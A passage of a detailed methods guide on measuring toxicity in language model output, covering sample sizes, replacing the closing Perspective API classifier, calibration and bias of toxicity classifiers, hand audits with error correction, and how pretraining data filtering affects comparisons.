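Medical researchers use the same bound for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for them. Similarly, a toxicity classifier could miss abuse. All of these intervals account only for sampling error, so errors in the classifier's labels need a separate correction.

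### How many samples a comparison needs

Before sampling, a researcher can calculate how many passages it will take to detect a given difference. The answer depends on the power wanted, which is the chance that the test will detect the difference if it exists. For two models with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of passages per model is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

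For 0.70% and 0.38%, the bracket is 0.0107 and the squared difference is 0.0000102, so *n* is about 8,200. The comparison would then depend on only about 57 toxic passages from one model and 31 from the other. With 4,096 passages per model, the number Korbak and colleagues used for their averages, the power would be only about 50%. With 1,000 it would be about 16%.

| Rates to tell apart | Passages per model, 80% power |
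|---|---|
| 1.6% and 0.8% | 2,900 |
| 0.70% and 0.38% | 8,200 |
| 0.38% and 0.16% | 8,700 |
| 0.10% and 0.05% | 47,000 |

Detecting that one model's toxicity rate is half another's takes about 47/*p* passages from each model, where *p* is the higher rate, so less toxic models require larger samples.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a related formula for benchmarks where two models answer the same questions. Comparing answers question by question removes the variation in difficulty, which often reduces the number of questions needed. Unprompted passages can't be paired this way, because the tenth passage from one model has no connection with the tenth from another.

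A researcher comparing several models also needs to correct for the number of comparisons, since each one adds another chance of a false positive. When *evalci* reanalysed a public leaderboard with such a correction, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

### Choosing a summary

For most unprompted measurements, the per-sample toxic rate is the best main figure. It does not depend on *k*, it has a simple confidence interval, and it can be compared with the toxic rate of the training text. Welbl and colleagues found that 0.6% of the documents in C4, their web corpus, were toxic, close to their standard model's 0.70%. Gehman and colleagues found 4.3% for GPT-2's training text, well above the model's 1.6%. These comparisons are rough because the classifier scored whole training documents but only 20-token passages of model output.

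Toxicity probability is useful for estimating exposure, such as the chance that someone who reads 50 unprompted outputs will see at least one that is toxic. Here, *k* should be the number of outputs the person reads, and the researcher can calculate the probability from *p*.

Expected maximum toxicity is useful mainly for comparison with earlier studies that report it at the same *k*. Welbl and colleagues point out that Perspective's score is the classifier's certainty that a text is toxic, so the metric doesn't measure how bad a model's worst output is. A passage scoring 0.9 is not necessarily more abusive than one scoring 0.6.

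The mean score can help compare two models when toxic passages are too rare to count reliably, as long as the same classifier scores both. It should come with a histogram of the scores, which shows whether a change in the mean came from the toxic passages or from small shifts among the harmless ones.

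## Choosing and running a toxicity classifier

The same passages can get different toxicity rates from different classifiers, or from one classifier that changes between runs. Gehman and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues both used Perspective API, which will close at the end of 2026. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify, an open model. A researcher starting now has to choose a replacement for Perspective and understand what its old scores meant.

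### How a classifier learns from annotated comments

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have rated. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, used Jigsaw's documentation, public code and interviews to reconstruct how Jigsaw trained Perspective. Crowdworkers read comments, some from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles, and rated each on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label and trained a neural network to predict that label from the comment's words.

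The network's score estimates how likely a reader is to see the text as toxic. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub discussion, gives the example of a plain insult that might score 0.8, meaning 8 out of 10 people would call it toxic. A mild but unmistakable insult can score higher than a veiled threat because more readers would agree that it is toxic.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. They point out that its published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, but the instructions for labeling its training data let workers call a comment toxic for either reason alone. The classifier therefore learned a broader category than the definition most studies quote.

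### What a score of 0.9 means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9 are toxic. Gehman and colleagues treated Perspective's scores as calibrated, noting that Jigsaw had used isotonic regression, a method that fits a rising curve from raw scores to the share of texts that people labelled toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real corpus.

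Both descriptions of Jigsaw's method can be true, but the objection undermines the probability reading wherever toxicity is rare. In a half-toxic set, a score of 0.9 means that nine toxic texts get that score for every clean one. If only 1% of texts are toxic, there are 99 clean texts for every toxic one, so the same nine toxic texts come with 99 clean ones. The chance that a text scoring 0.9 is toxic is then 9 in 108, or about 8%. In general, if *s* is the score and *r* is the true share of toxic texts, the corrected probability *q* follows from

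$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{r}{1-r}$$

| Score | Half of texts toxic | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 50% |

The calculation assumes that the classifier gives high scores to the same fraction of toxic texts in the new collection as in Jigsaw's set, and likewise for clean texts. Model output may break both assumptions, so the table shows how large the error could be and is not a correction for real scores.

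A test on real tweets found an error in the same direction. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) had five trained annotators label 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. The tweets were spread evenly across Perspective's scale. A tweet that Perspective scored at about 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being labelled toxic by most of the annotators. Some of the gap may come from the annotators' standards, which varied widely. One labelled 12 of the tweets toxic and another labelled 103. Perspective still ranked the tweets fairly well, with an AUC (the chance that a toxic text scores higher than a non-toxic one) of 0.90, compared with the 0.97 that Gehman and colleagues cite for the model.

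Vidgen and colleagues then fitted a new curve to predict the human labels from the scores. On held-out tweets, it cut the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome) from 0.25 to 0.06. Predicting 50% for every tweet would also give 0.25. Other researchers can do the same for their own texts with up to about 1,000 labelled examples, sampled evenly across the scores.

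A researcher can add up recalibrated probabilities, but not raw Perspective scores, to estimate how many passages are toxic. If 50 passages each have a probability of 0.2, about ten should be toxic.

### The character limit and unannounced retraining

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. Passages of 20 tokens fit easily, but a 128-token passage can exceed the limit, leaving its end unscored. The limit matters more for training documents, because a web page of several thousand characters is scored only on its opening. A researcher can split long texts into pieces, but then has to decide how to combine the scores. Taking the highest score makes long documents look more toxic, for the same reason that expected maximum toxicity rises with *k*.

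Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time, announced only some of the changes and gave users no way to request an earlier version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, more than two years after its release. The paper reports 49% fewer toxic prompts, although its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

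Many of these changes corrected mistakes. The prompt "Are you developing an IoT product" scored 0.78 in 2020 and 0.02 in 2023. Some prompts containing unusual compound swear words, which the older version had missed, rose above 0.5. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations that Gehman and colleagues had collected from GPT-2 and the other models, toxicity fell for both toxic and non-toxic prompts. GPT-2's unprompted rate of 1.6%, which was also calculated from 2020 scores, would probably fall too if its outputs were rescored.

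The updates also changed comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, listed 37 models whose outputs its maintainers had scored at different times. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs. The values of 13 models changed on HELM's main toxicity measure, which led to 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first is least toxic. Copying a baseline figure from an older paper risks the same error, which usually favours the new method because later versions of Perspective tended to give lower scores.

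### Text that classifiers misjudge

Classifiers can give a harmless sentence a high toxicity score because it mentions a minority. Slides from Jigsaw show a naively trained model scoring "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82 and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" at 0.46. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the problem to the training data, where raters had labelled most of the comments containing identity terms as toxic, so the model learned to treat those terms as signs of abuse. Jigsaw responded by adding Wikipedia articles that contained such terms to the training data, labelled as non-toxic. Rieder and Skop say this worked well for the 51 identity terms Jigsaw had selected, but they question how anyone should choose such a list.

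Later audits still found over-flagging. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective disproportionately flagged LGBTQIA+ content, reclaimed slurs and African-American English. VentureBeat reported in *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* that, in a 2019 study by University of Washington researchers, Perspective was more likely to label tweets offensive if they were in "Black-aligned" English than in "white-aligned" English.

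Perspective also misses hate that contains no offensive words, such as a politely worded stereotype. Hartmann and colleagues describe these misses as systematic. They also cite a test on congressional tweets in which Perspective's scores matched human labels of political incivility poorly at every threshold. The best F1 score was 0.33, where 1 would mean flagging every uncivil tweet and no others. Some disagreement was to be expected, because incivility is not quite the same as toxicity.

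Errors differ between languages too. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions with Perspective. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English, and they estimate that moderators relying on the scores would act on about four times as many tweets in German. In a separate sample of tweets from German-speaking countries, a few exact values made up more than 10% of the scores, which suggests a fault in the model. A researcher should therefore not use Perspective's scores to compare a German model with an English one.

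An unprompted base model also writes product pages, program code and lists of links, which are unlike the comments Perspective was trained on. Perspective probably misjudged the IoT prompt for this reason, and human readers agreed with its labels less often on GPT-2's passages than on web pages. Such errors can distort a comparison between two models that write about different subjects. If a filter removes many harmless pages about minorities from one model's training data, that model will mention minorities less often and trigger fewer false positives. Its measured toxicity rate will then fall even if it writes just as much real abuse. This problem is harder to notice when the same classifier both filters the data and measures the toxicity.

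### What the closure does to old results

After December 31, 2026, nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective or check an old score. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration, according to Perspective API's closure notice. The published rates will still describe the models tested, but they will not be comparable with rates from another classifier. The best remedy is to rescore the old passages with the new classifier, which is possible only if the original researchers released them.

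Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. They queried Perspective between May and August 2026 and obtained scores for 95.7% of the records. Most failures were in languages that Perspective does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Each record holds an identifier, six scores and the time of the query. The archive leaves out the texts, so users have to fetch them from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available.

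A researcher can use the archive, which includes RealToxicityPrompts, to compare a replacement classifier with Perspective on the same texts. The researcher can run the new classifier on RealToxicityPrompts, find the threshold at which it flags as many texts as Perspective did at 0.5, and read the texts on which the two disagree. That threshold may not be right for model output, which differs from the web sentences in the set.

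The archive has no scores for a new model's passages. It also can't reproduce results from 2020 or 2021, because its scores come from whatever version of Perspective Jigsaw was running in mid-2026. The scores contain Perspective's errors, so a replacement classifier that matches them closely is not necessarily accurate.

### The replacements

| Classifier | Keeping the version fixed | Definition of toxicity |
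|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Save the weights | Jigsaw's, through its training data |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | OpenAI can change the model behind the name | Thirteen fixed categories |
| Open-weight guard models | Save the weights and the policy text | Whatever the researcher writes |
| Language model as judge | Save the prompt and settings, and the weights if they are public | Whatever the researcher writes |

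Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Its developers trained it on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so its definition of toxicity stays close to the one in the earlier literature. The developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent, and that it may be biased against vulnerable groups. Users on GitHub report that it fails on texts longer than 512 tokens, but unprompted passages are seldom that long.

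OpenAI's moderation endpoint runs on the company's computers. It is free, as Perspective was, and makes researchers just as dependent on the company running it. The name "omni-moderation-latest" refers to whichever model OpenAI currently runs, so scores could change without the researcher noticing. The endpoint scores categories such as harassment and violence but has no general toxicity score. Combining the categories into one rate would not measure toxicity as the earlier studies defined it.

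Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models that check text against a written policy. The researcher supplies the policy and can use Perspective's definition of toxicity or a narrower one. Rewording the policy may change the measured toxicity rate, so the policy's exact text is part of the classifier's version.

A general-purpose language model can also classify passages if the researcher gives it a definition of toxicity and asks whether each passage is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues want researchers who do this to disclose the system prompt and parameters. If the model is hosted, its owner may update or withdraw it, as happened with Perspective. If the model outputs only yes or no, the researcher can calculate the share of samples that are toxic, but not a mean score or expected maximum toxicity.

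Detoxify covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. Guard models and general-purpose models often accept more languages, but they may not classify toxicity accurately in all of them. Hartmann and colleagues recommend testing and reporting accuracy separately for each language.

They compare the designs of these tools but do not test how well the tools agree with people. They cite a 2025 study based on a representative day of tweets, in which Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still did better than academic models. Switching to an open classifier may therefore make the labels worse. Newer language models also make mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* describes research in which GPT-4o frequently misread hate expressed through metaphor, while Llama Guard and ShieldGemma often classified it as harmless.

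Agreement also depends on who does the labelling. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. A classifier may match one group's labels well and another's badly, so a published agreement figure is only a rough guide to how well the classifier will do on a new model's passages.

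An open-weight classifier with saved weights is the safest choice for most unprompted measurements. Detoxify makes sense for comparing results with those of Korbak and colleagues or Gao and colleagues. Also scoring the same passages with a guard model shows whether a difference between two language models depends on the classifier.

### Choosing a threshold

Outside language-model research, the threshold is often higher than 0.5. Nogara and colleagues report that studies of social media generally use a threshold between 0.5 and 0.7, and Vidgen and colleagues report that Jigsaw recommended 0.8. The choice matters most when toxic texts are rare. In the election data, one candidate received ten tweets that scored above 0.7 but only two above 0.8.

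A threshold does not carry over from one classifier to another, because 0.5 on Detoxify need not flag the same passages as 0.5 on Perspective. The right choice depends on the purpose:

- To stay close to older results, the researcher can match the new threshold to Perspective's using the archive.
- To estimate the true share of toxic passages, the researcher can label a random sample by hand and pick the threshold at which false positives and missed toxic passages are equal in number, since the two errors then cancel in the total.
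- To compare two models, the researcher can report the rates at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which shows whether the result depends on the cut-off.

In every case, the researcher should fix the threshold before seeing which model it favours.

### What to record about the scoring

Small differences in scoring can make two studies incomparable. Gehman and colleagues define a toxic text in their paper as one scoring 0.5 or more, but their code counts only scores above 0.5, as Pozzobon and colleagues found. HELM's maintainers used the score that Perspective gave to the first section it picked out of a text, while Gehman and colleagues used the score for the whole text. Besides the classifier's version and the threshold, a complete record of the scoring includes:

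- a saved copy of the classifier's weights, where possible
- the date of scoring, which is the only guide to the version when a service gives no version number
- the score used, such as general toxicity or insult, and whether it covers the whole text or part of it
- whether a score exactly equal to the threshold counts as toxic
- the language setting, the rule for splitting or shortening long texts, and the number of passages that received no score
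- for a guard model or a judge, the full prompt and the sampling settings
- the score of every passage

A team that adds models to a comparison over several months should also rescore a fixed control set of passages each time, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend for benchmarks. If the control set's toxicity scores change, the classifier has changed, and the team needs to rescore the earlier models.

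## Checking the classifier's labels by hand

Saving the classifier's weights makes its errors repeatable but doesn't remove them. To find out how often it mislabels a particular model's passages, someone has to read some of them.

The flagged passages are few and should contain most of the toxicity, but reading only those measures false positives and not misses. A toxic passage that scored 0.1 would go unread. A researcher who finds 80 toxic passages among 130 flagged ones knows that the model wrote at least 80, but not how many more. A plain random sample would cover both kinds of error, but inefficiently. If 1% of a model's passages are toxic, 630 random ones would include only about six.

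### A two-part audit

The researcher can instead read all the flagged passages (or a random sample if there are too many) and a separate random sample of the unflagged ones. If the researcher reads *m* of a group's *N* passages and finds that *a* of them are toxic, the group contains about *N* × *a*/*m* toxic passages. Adding the two groups' estimates and dividing by the total number of passages gives the estimated toxicity rate.

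In this invented example, a model has written 10,000 passages.

| Group | Passages | Read | Toxic among those read | Estimated toxic passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 130 | 130 | 80 | 80 |
| Unflagged | 9,870 | 500 | 2 | 39 |
| Total | 10,000 | 630 | 82 | 119 |

The estimated rate is about 1.2%. The classifier's own figure of 1.3% is close only because its 50 false positives and roughly 39 misses nearly cancel, which might not happen with another model.

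Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged passages, where each toxic passage the reader finds represents about 20. If the reader had found four instead of two, the estimated total rate would have been 1.6%. The Wilson interval for 2 in 500 is 0.11% to 1.45%, which corresponds to 11 to 143 missed passages and a total rate of 0.9% to 2.2%. The classifier's detection rate, the share of toxic passages it flags, is even less certain, with a best estimate of 67% and a range of 36% to 88%. Its false-positive rate, the share of clean passages it flags, is much more certain, at 50 out of about 9,880, or 0.5%.

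Reading 2,000 unflagged passages instead of 500 would roughly halve the uncertainty in the estimated number of toxic passages the classifier missed. Splitting the unflagged passages by score and sampling from each group also helps, because a missed passage is more likely to have scored 0.4 than 0.01. Suppose 870 of the unflagged passages scored above 0.1, and these include 30 of the 40 missed ones. Reading 250 from this group and 250 from the other 9,000, instead of 500 chosen at random from both, would cut the standard error of the estimate from about 28 passages to about 21.

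Pinterest uses a similar method to estimate how often its users see posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company samples posts with high risk scores more often, then corrects for this by giving each of them less weight. This raised the share of rule-breaking posts in its samples 6- to 11-fold. But in a simulation, favouring high scores too strongly made the confidence interval almost three times as wide as a moderate setting did, because the few low-scoring posts left in the sample each had a very large weight. An audit of model output therefore needs a reasonable number of the lowest-scoring passages.

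### Why errors matter more as models get cleaner

Let *t* be the true toxicity rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The flagged rate, *g*, is then

$$g = d\,t + f\,(1-t)$$

The table shows the result for a classifier that catches 80% of toxic passages and flags 0.5% of clean ones.

| True toxicity rate | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.30% | 38% |
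| 0.5% | 0.90% | 55% |
| 0.2% | 0.66% | 76% |
| 0 | 0.50% | 100% |

If a change in training cuts the true rate by 80%, from 1% to 0.2%, the flagged rate falls by only about 49%, from about 1.3% to 0.66%. About three-quarters of the remaining flags are false. This happens even though the classifier is no worse than before, because the model writes fewer toxic passages but about as many clean ones, some of which the classifier flags by mistake.

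Misses matter less than false positives at these rates. A classifier that detects 80% of toxic passages misses only a fifth of them, while its false positives can outnumber the toxic passages many times over. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of posts break a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two errors balance when the true rate equals *f* divided by the sum of *f* and the miss rate. For the classifier in the table, that rate is 2.4%, so it overstates true rates below 2.4% and understates those above. Most of the unprompted rates published so far are below 2.4%.

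### Correcting a rate for the classifier's errors

Solving the equation for *t* gives a correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$t = \frac{g-f}{d-f}$$

For a flagged rate of 1.295%, the formula gives (1.295 − 0.5) / (80 − 0.5), or 1%, which is the correct rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula the same way for a language model grading another model's answers.

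If *d* and *f* come from a two-part audit of the same passages, the formula returns the audit's own estimate. The formula is useful for passages that nobody has read, such as a larger batch from the same model. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying it once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the invented example, the false-positive rate is more than a third of the measured rate.

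The correction is fragile when toxicity is rare. Suppose the flagged rate is 0.66%. If *f* is 0.5%, the corrected rate is 0.2%, but if *f* is 0.4% the corrected rate is 0.33%, and if *f* is 0.7% it is negative. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{d-f}\sqrt{\frac{g(1-g)}{n}+(1-t)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+t^2\,\frac{d(1-d)}{m_1}}$$

Here *n* is the number of passages the classifier scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of clean and toxic passages people labelled to estimate *f* and *d*. With 10,000 scored passages, 1,000 clean ones and 100 toxic ones, the 0.2% estimate has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the estimate is almost useless. Nearly all of the error comes from *f*, because 1,000 clean passages would contain only about five false positives. A two-part audit measures *f* much better for the same amount of reading,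 since the 130 flagged passages include every false positive among the 10,000. That would reduce the standard error to about 0.14 points, which is still large for a rate of 0.2%.

Applying the classifier's error rates on one model's text to another model's text is even riskier. Suppose filtering cuts a model's true rate of toxic text from 0.4% to 0.2%, but the filtered model writes about subjects that the classifier often misjudges, so the classifier's false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 0.8%. A researcher who uses 0.5% for both models would get corrected rates of 0.4% and 0.58%, and conclude that filtering made the model more toxic.

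Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Fiedler compared two models' accuracy on biology questions from a public benchmark, using language models to grade the answers. The graders distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other. When the comparison was corrected using shared error rates, it confidently favoured the wrong model. In some of Fiedler's simulations, correcting with shared error rates was worse than not correcting at all. The safest approach is to audit each model separately. The error rates also apply to only one version of the classifier, so they go out of date if its owner retrains it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

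The correction cannot help if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, reports a batch in which the check flagged nothing. A flagged rate near zero could mean that the model produces little toxic text or that the classifier misses most of the toxic text, and the only way to tell is to read unflagged passages.

### What hand checks have found

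Gehman and two co-authors checked the Perspective classifier by judging 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 passages themselves. They agreed with it on 88% of the documents and 80% of the passages, and their judgements correlated with its scores at 0.83 for documents and 0.65 for passages. With only 100 texts of each kind, the gap in agreement could be chance, but the drop in correlation is harder to attribute to chance.

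An agreement percentage also doesn't separate false positives from misses, so it can't be used in the correction. *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (2025) had two annotators check Perspective's labels on a set of Twitter posts, half toxic and half not. They agreed with the labels 89.7% and 92.8% of the time. With 90% agreement on such a set and a classifier that flags 1.3% of a whole collection, the collection's true toxicity rate would be about 1% if all the disagreements were false positives and about 21% if they were all misses.

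Welbl and colleagues ran a much larger check, using 300 samples from each version of their model, including versions trained on filtered text and versions that used other methods to reduce toxicity. At least three annotators from a pool of 49 rated each sample as "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "not sure". A random selection would have included few high scores, so they drew 15% of the samples from texts scoring 0.75 or more and another 15% from those between 0.5 and 0.75. They then weighted the ratings to compensate.

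They measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D_o* is the average disagreement between ratings of the same text, and *D_e* is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole set. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Welbl and colleagues got 0.48, so annotators disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. If one rating in ten were "toxic", for example, two random ratings would differ 18% of the time, and an alpha of 0.48 would mean that two people rating the same text differed about 9% of the time and agreed about 91% of the time. Alpha is more informative than percentage agreement when toxicity is rare, because annotators can agree on most texts just by calling nearly everything clean.

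Model versions with lower Perspective scores generally had lower average human toxicity ratings too, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But the highest scores became much less reliable. Among samples scoring above 0.75, annotators judged far fewer toxic than expected from their scores, and after strong filtering or a combination of methods, most were false positives. The evidence for the strongest combination is thin because it left only three samples in that range.

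Some of the false positives mentioned minorities. In the most heavily filtered model's output, 30.2% of the samples scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the unfiltered model. One of the researchers read 50 samples as a rough check on such flags and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. Perspective also made errors that are harder to explain, giving 0.90 to a description of a beer and 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons.

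The correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings fell from 0.49 for the unfiltered model to 0.30 for the most heavily filtered one. For a second classifier, which the researchers had not used to filter the training data, the correlation fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. This is possibly because filtering with Perspective removed the kinds of abuse it recognises best and left its mistakes behind. If so, checking labels by hand matters most when the same classifier both filtered the data and scored the output.

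All of these samples were continuations of prompts, a quarter of them toxic, so the percentages don't apply directly to unprompted text. A model is more likely to write "gay" after a prompt about gay people than after an end-of-sequence token. But false flags could outnumber true ones even more in unprompted text, because toxic passages are rarer there.

### Instructions, blind rating and disagreement

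Welbl and colleagues adapted the instructions Perspective gives its annotators so that the human labels would be comparable with Perspective's scores. Their annotators judged whether the continuation added to the toxicity of the prompt. For unprompted passages, the researcher can ask about the passage alone.

The definition of toxicity leaves many cases open. Welbl and colleagues list several that confused their annotators, and an audit needs a written rule for each before anyone starts reading:

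- neutral reports of war or crime
- quotations of abuse, including quotations that the writer condemns
- sarcasm, and rudeness towards hateful groups such as Nazis
- discriminatory political opinions
- slurs that a minority group has reclaimed
- sexual content that isn't abusive
- text that only half makes sense

Reclaimed slurs show why the labelling rule has to suit model output. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity, so it can't safely use a slur that members of a group might use among themselves. They accept that some applications may need a different rule. Researchers should publish their labelling instructions with their results, whichever rule they choose. Hartmann and colleagues complain that Jigsaw did not document Perspective's labelling procedures or its annotators' backgrounds.

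Readers should not know a passage's score or which model wrote it. In the two-part audit, the researcher can shuffle the 130 flagged passages in with the 500 unflagged ones, so that nobody expects a given passage to be toxic. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) showed some of 410 annotators a language model's suggestions on subjective labelling tasks. The annotators who saw suggestions often adopted them, and became more confident but no faster. When the researchers used these labels to grade language models, the models appeared more accurate than against labels people had made on their own. An audit that shows readers the classifier's label could make the classifier look more accurate in the same way.

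In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a method for making language models less toxic. Two annotators rated 60 outputs without knowing which method had produced them, and agreed on toxicity 87% of the time. They gave the original model's outputs an average toxicity score of 0.240, compared with 0.184 for outputs produced with the method. Even with blind rating, a difference of that size could easily be chance in such a small sample.

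At least three people should read every passage in the unflagged sample, because a single mistaken "toxic" label there adds about 20 passages to the estimate. Getting second opinions only on the passages that someone called toxic would bias the estimate, since they could lower it but never raise it. The researcher also has to decide how to combine the ratings. Welbl and colleagues dropped the "not sure" ratings and averaged the rest, but they note that a text could instead count as toxic if any annotator says so. Reporting the rate both by majority vote and by counting every text that at least one annotator called toxic shows how much it depends on that choice.

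### Protecting the annotators

Reading abuse for hours is unpleasant and can be harmful. Welbl and colleagues had an ethics committee review their study, gave annotators about an hour of training that included a module on wellbeing, and paid them for their time, not for each text. Annotators could switch to other work or leave the task, and some left. The researchers also limited texts scoring above 0.5 to 30% of the material. Even so, 30% of annotators said at some point that the task was "much more" harmful to their wellbeing than similar work without toxic text, and another 32% said "a bit more". Mixing flagged and unflagged passages, as in the two-part audit, also avoids long runs of abuse. In the invented example, 82 of the 630 passages are toxic, or about one in eight.

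### Language models as second readers

A language model can read all 10,000 passages without risking harm to human readers, and recent models can rate toxicity well. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had ten models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences from 1 to 7, and compared the results with the average ratings of 15 people per sentence. Across all prompts and scales tested, the models' average rating was off by 0.16 points, compared with 0.82 for Perspective and 1.03 for Detoxify, which both rated toxicity too low. Part of that gap may come from converting the classifiers' probabilities to the 1–7 scale, which measures severity. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt's wording or the rating scale.

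Those sentences covered a range of toxicity by design, which makes the test easier than finding a few toxic passages among thousands of clean ones. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, give figures for a rough estimate of the harder task. They had GPT-5-mini label texts from nine language models for hate speech, a narrower category than toxicity, and checked 900 of its labels by hand. It caught 92% of the hateful texts, and 79% of the texts it labelled hateful were hateful. About a quarter of the 900 texts were hateful, and the counts imply that it wrongly labelled about 9% of the rest. At that error rate, if only 1% of a model's passages were hateful, GPT-5-mini would label almost 10% as hateful, and about nine in ten of those labels would be wrong.

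GPT-5-mini's accuracy also depended on which model had written the text. It matched the human labels on every text from the two newest OpenAI models in the study, neither of which produced any hate speech. It disagreed with the human labels on 36% of the texts from OPT, mostly by calling harmless text hateful. OPT is a base model, so its output is the closest in the study to text generated from an empty prompt.

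These results don't rule out using a language model for most of the labelling. Pinterest does this, but it first tests the model against the majority vote of three people, adjusts the instructions mainly to reduce false positives, and keeps sending a random sample of posts to human reviewers. For an unprompted measurement, a researcher can use a language model to help choose which passages people read. The model labels all 9,870 unflagged passages, and the researcher then reads a large share of those it labels toxic and a random sample of the rest, scaling up the results for each group separately. The final estimate then comes from human labels, and the model's mistakes make it less precise but don't bias it.

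## How pretraining text is filtered and how to set up a fair comparison

Researchers use toxicity rates to test whether removing toxic text from the pretraining data makes a model less toxic. The test works only if the removal of toxic text is the only difference between the filtered and unfiltered models, which is hard to arrange because filters remove a lot of non-toxic text too.

### How much toxic text there is

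Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus scored 0.5 or more on Perspective, twice the 2.1% in its public replica, OpenWebText. OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's corpus with a blocklist of words and Reddit communities, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the blocklist helped, because the two corpora cover different periods and share only about 29% of their documents. The blocklist clearly let a lot through, including at least 40,000 documents that users had linked to in r/The_Donald, a community that Reddit quarantined.

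The toxic share of C4, the web corpus that Welbl and colleagues used, was 0.6%, but C4's makers had already dropped every page containing a word from a list of insults, slurs and vulgar terms. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, used a version of C4 without that step, and filtering at a toxicity threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of their data. The word list could explain the whole gap only if it had removed almost a quarter of the corpus. Part of the gap may come from counting text instead of documents, because the documents that scored as toxic were about 2.5 times as long as average. A toxic share for C4 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used and whether the share counts documents or text.

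Toxicity also varies widely between sources, which an average doesn't show. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) split a mixture of 15 datasets into samples of 2,000 tokens, and 4.14% of the samples scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The share was 18% for one collection of books, 11% for a collection of stories, and under 1% for Wikipedia, program code and medical abstracts. A filter would therefore remove a much larger share of those books than of Wikipedia.

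### Filtering methods

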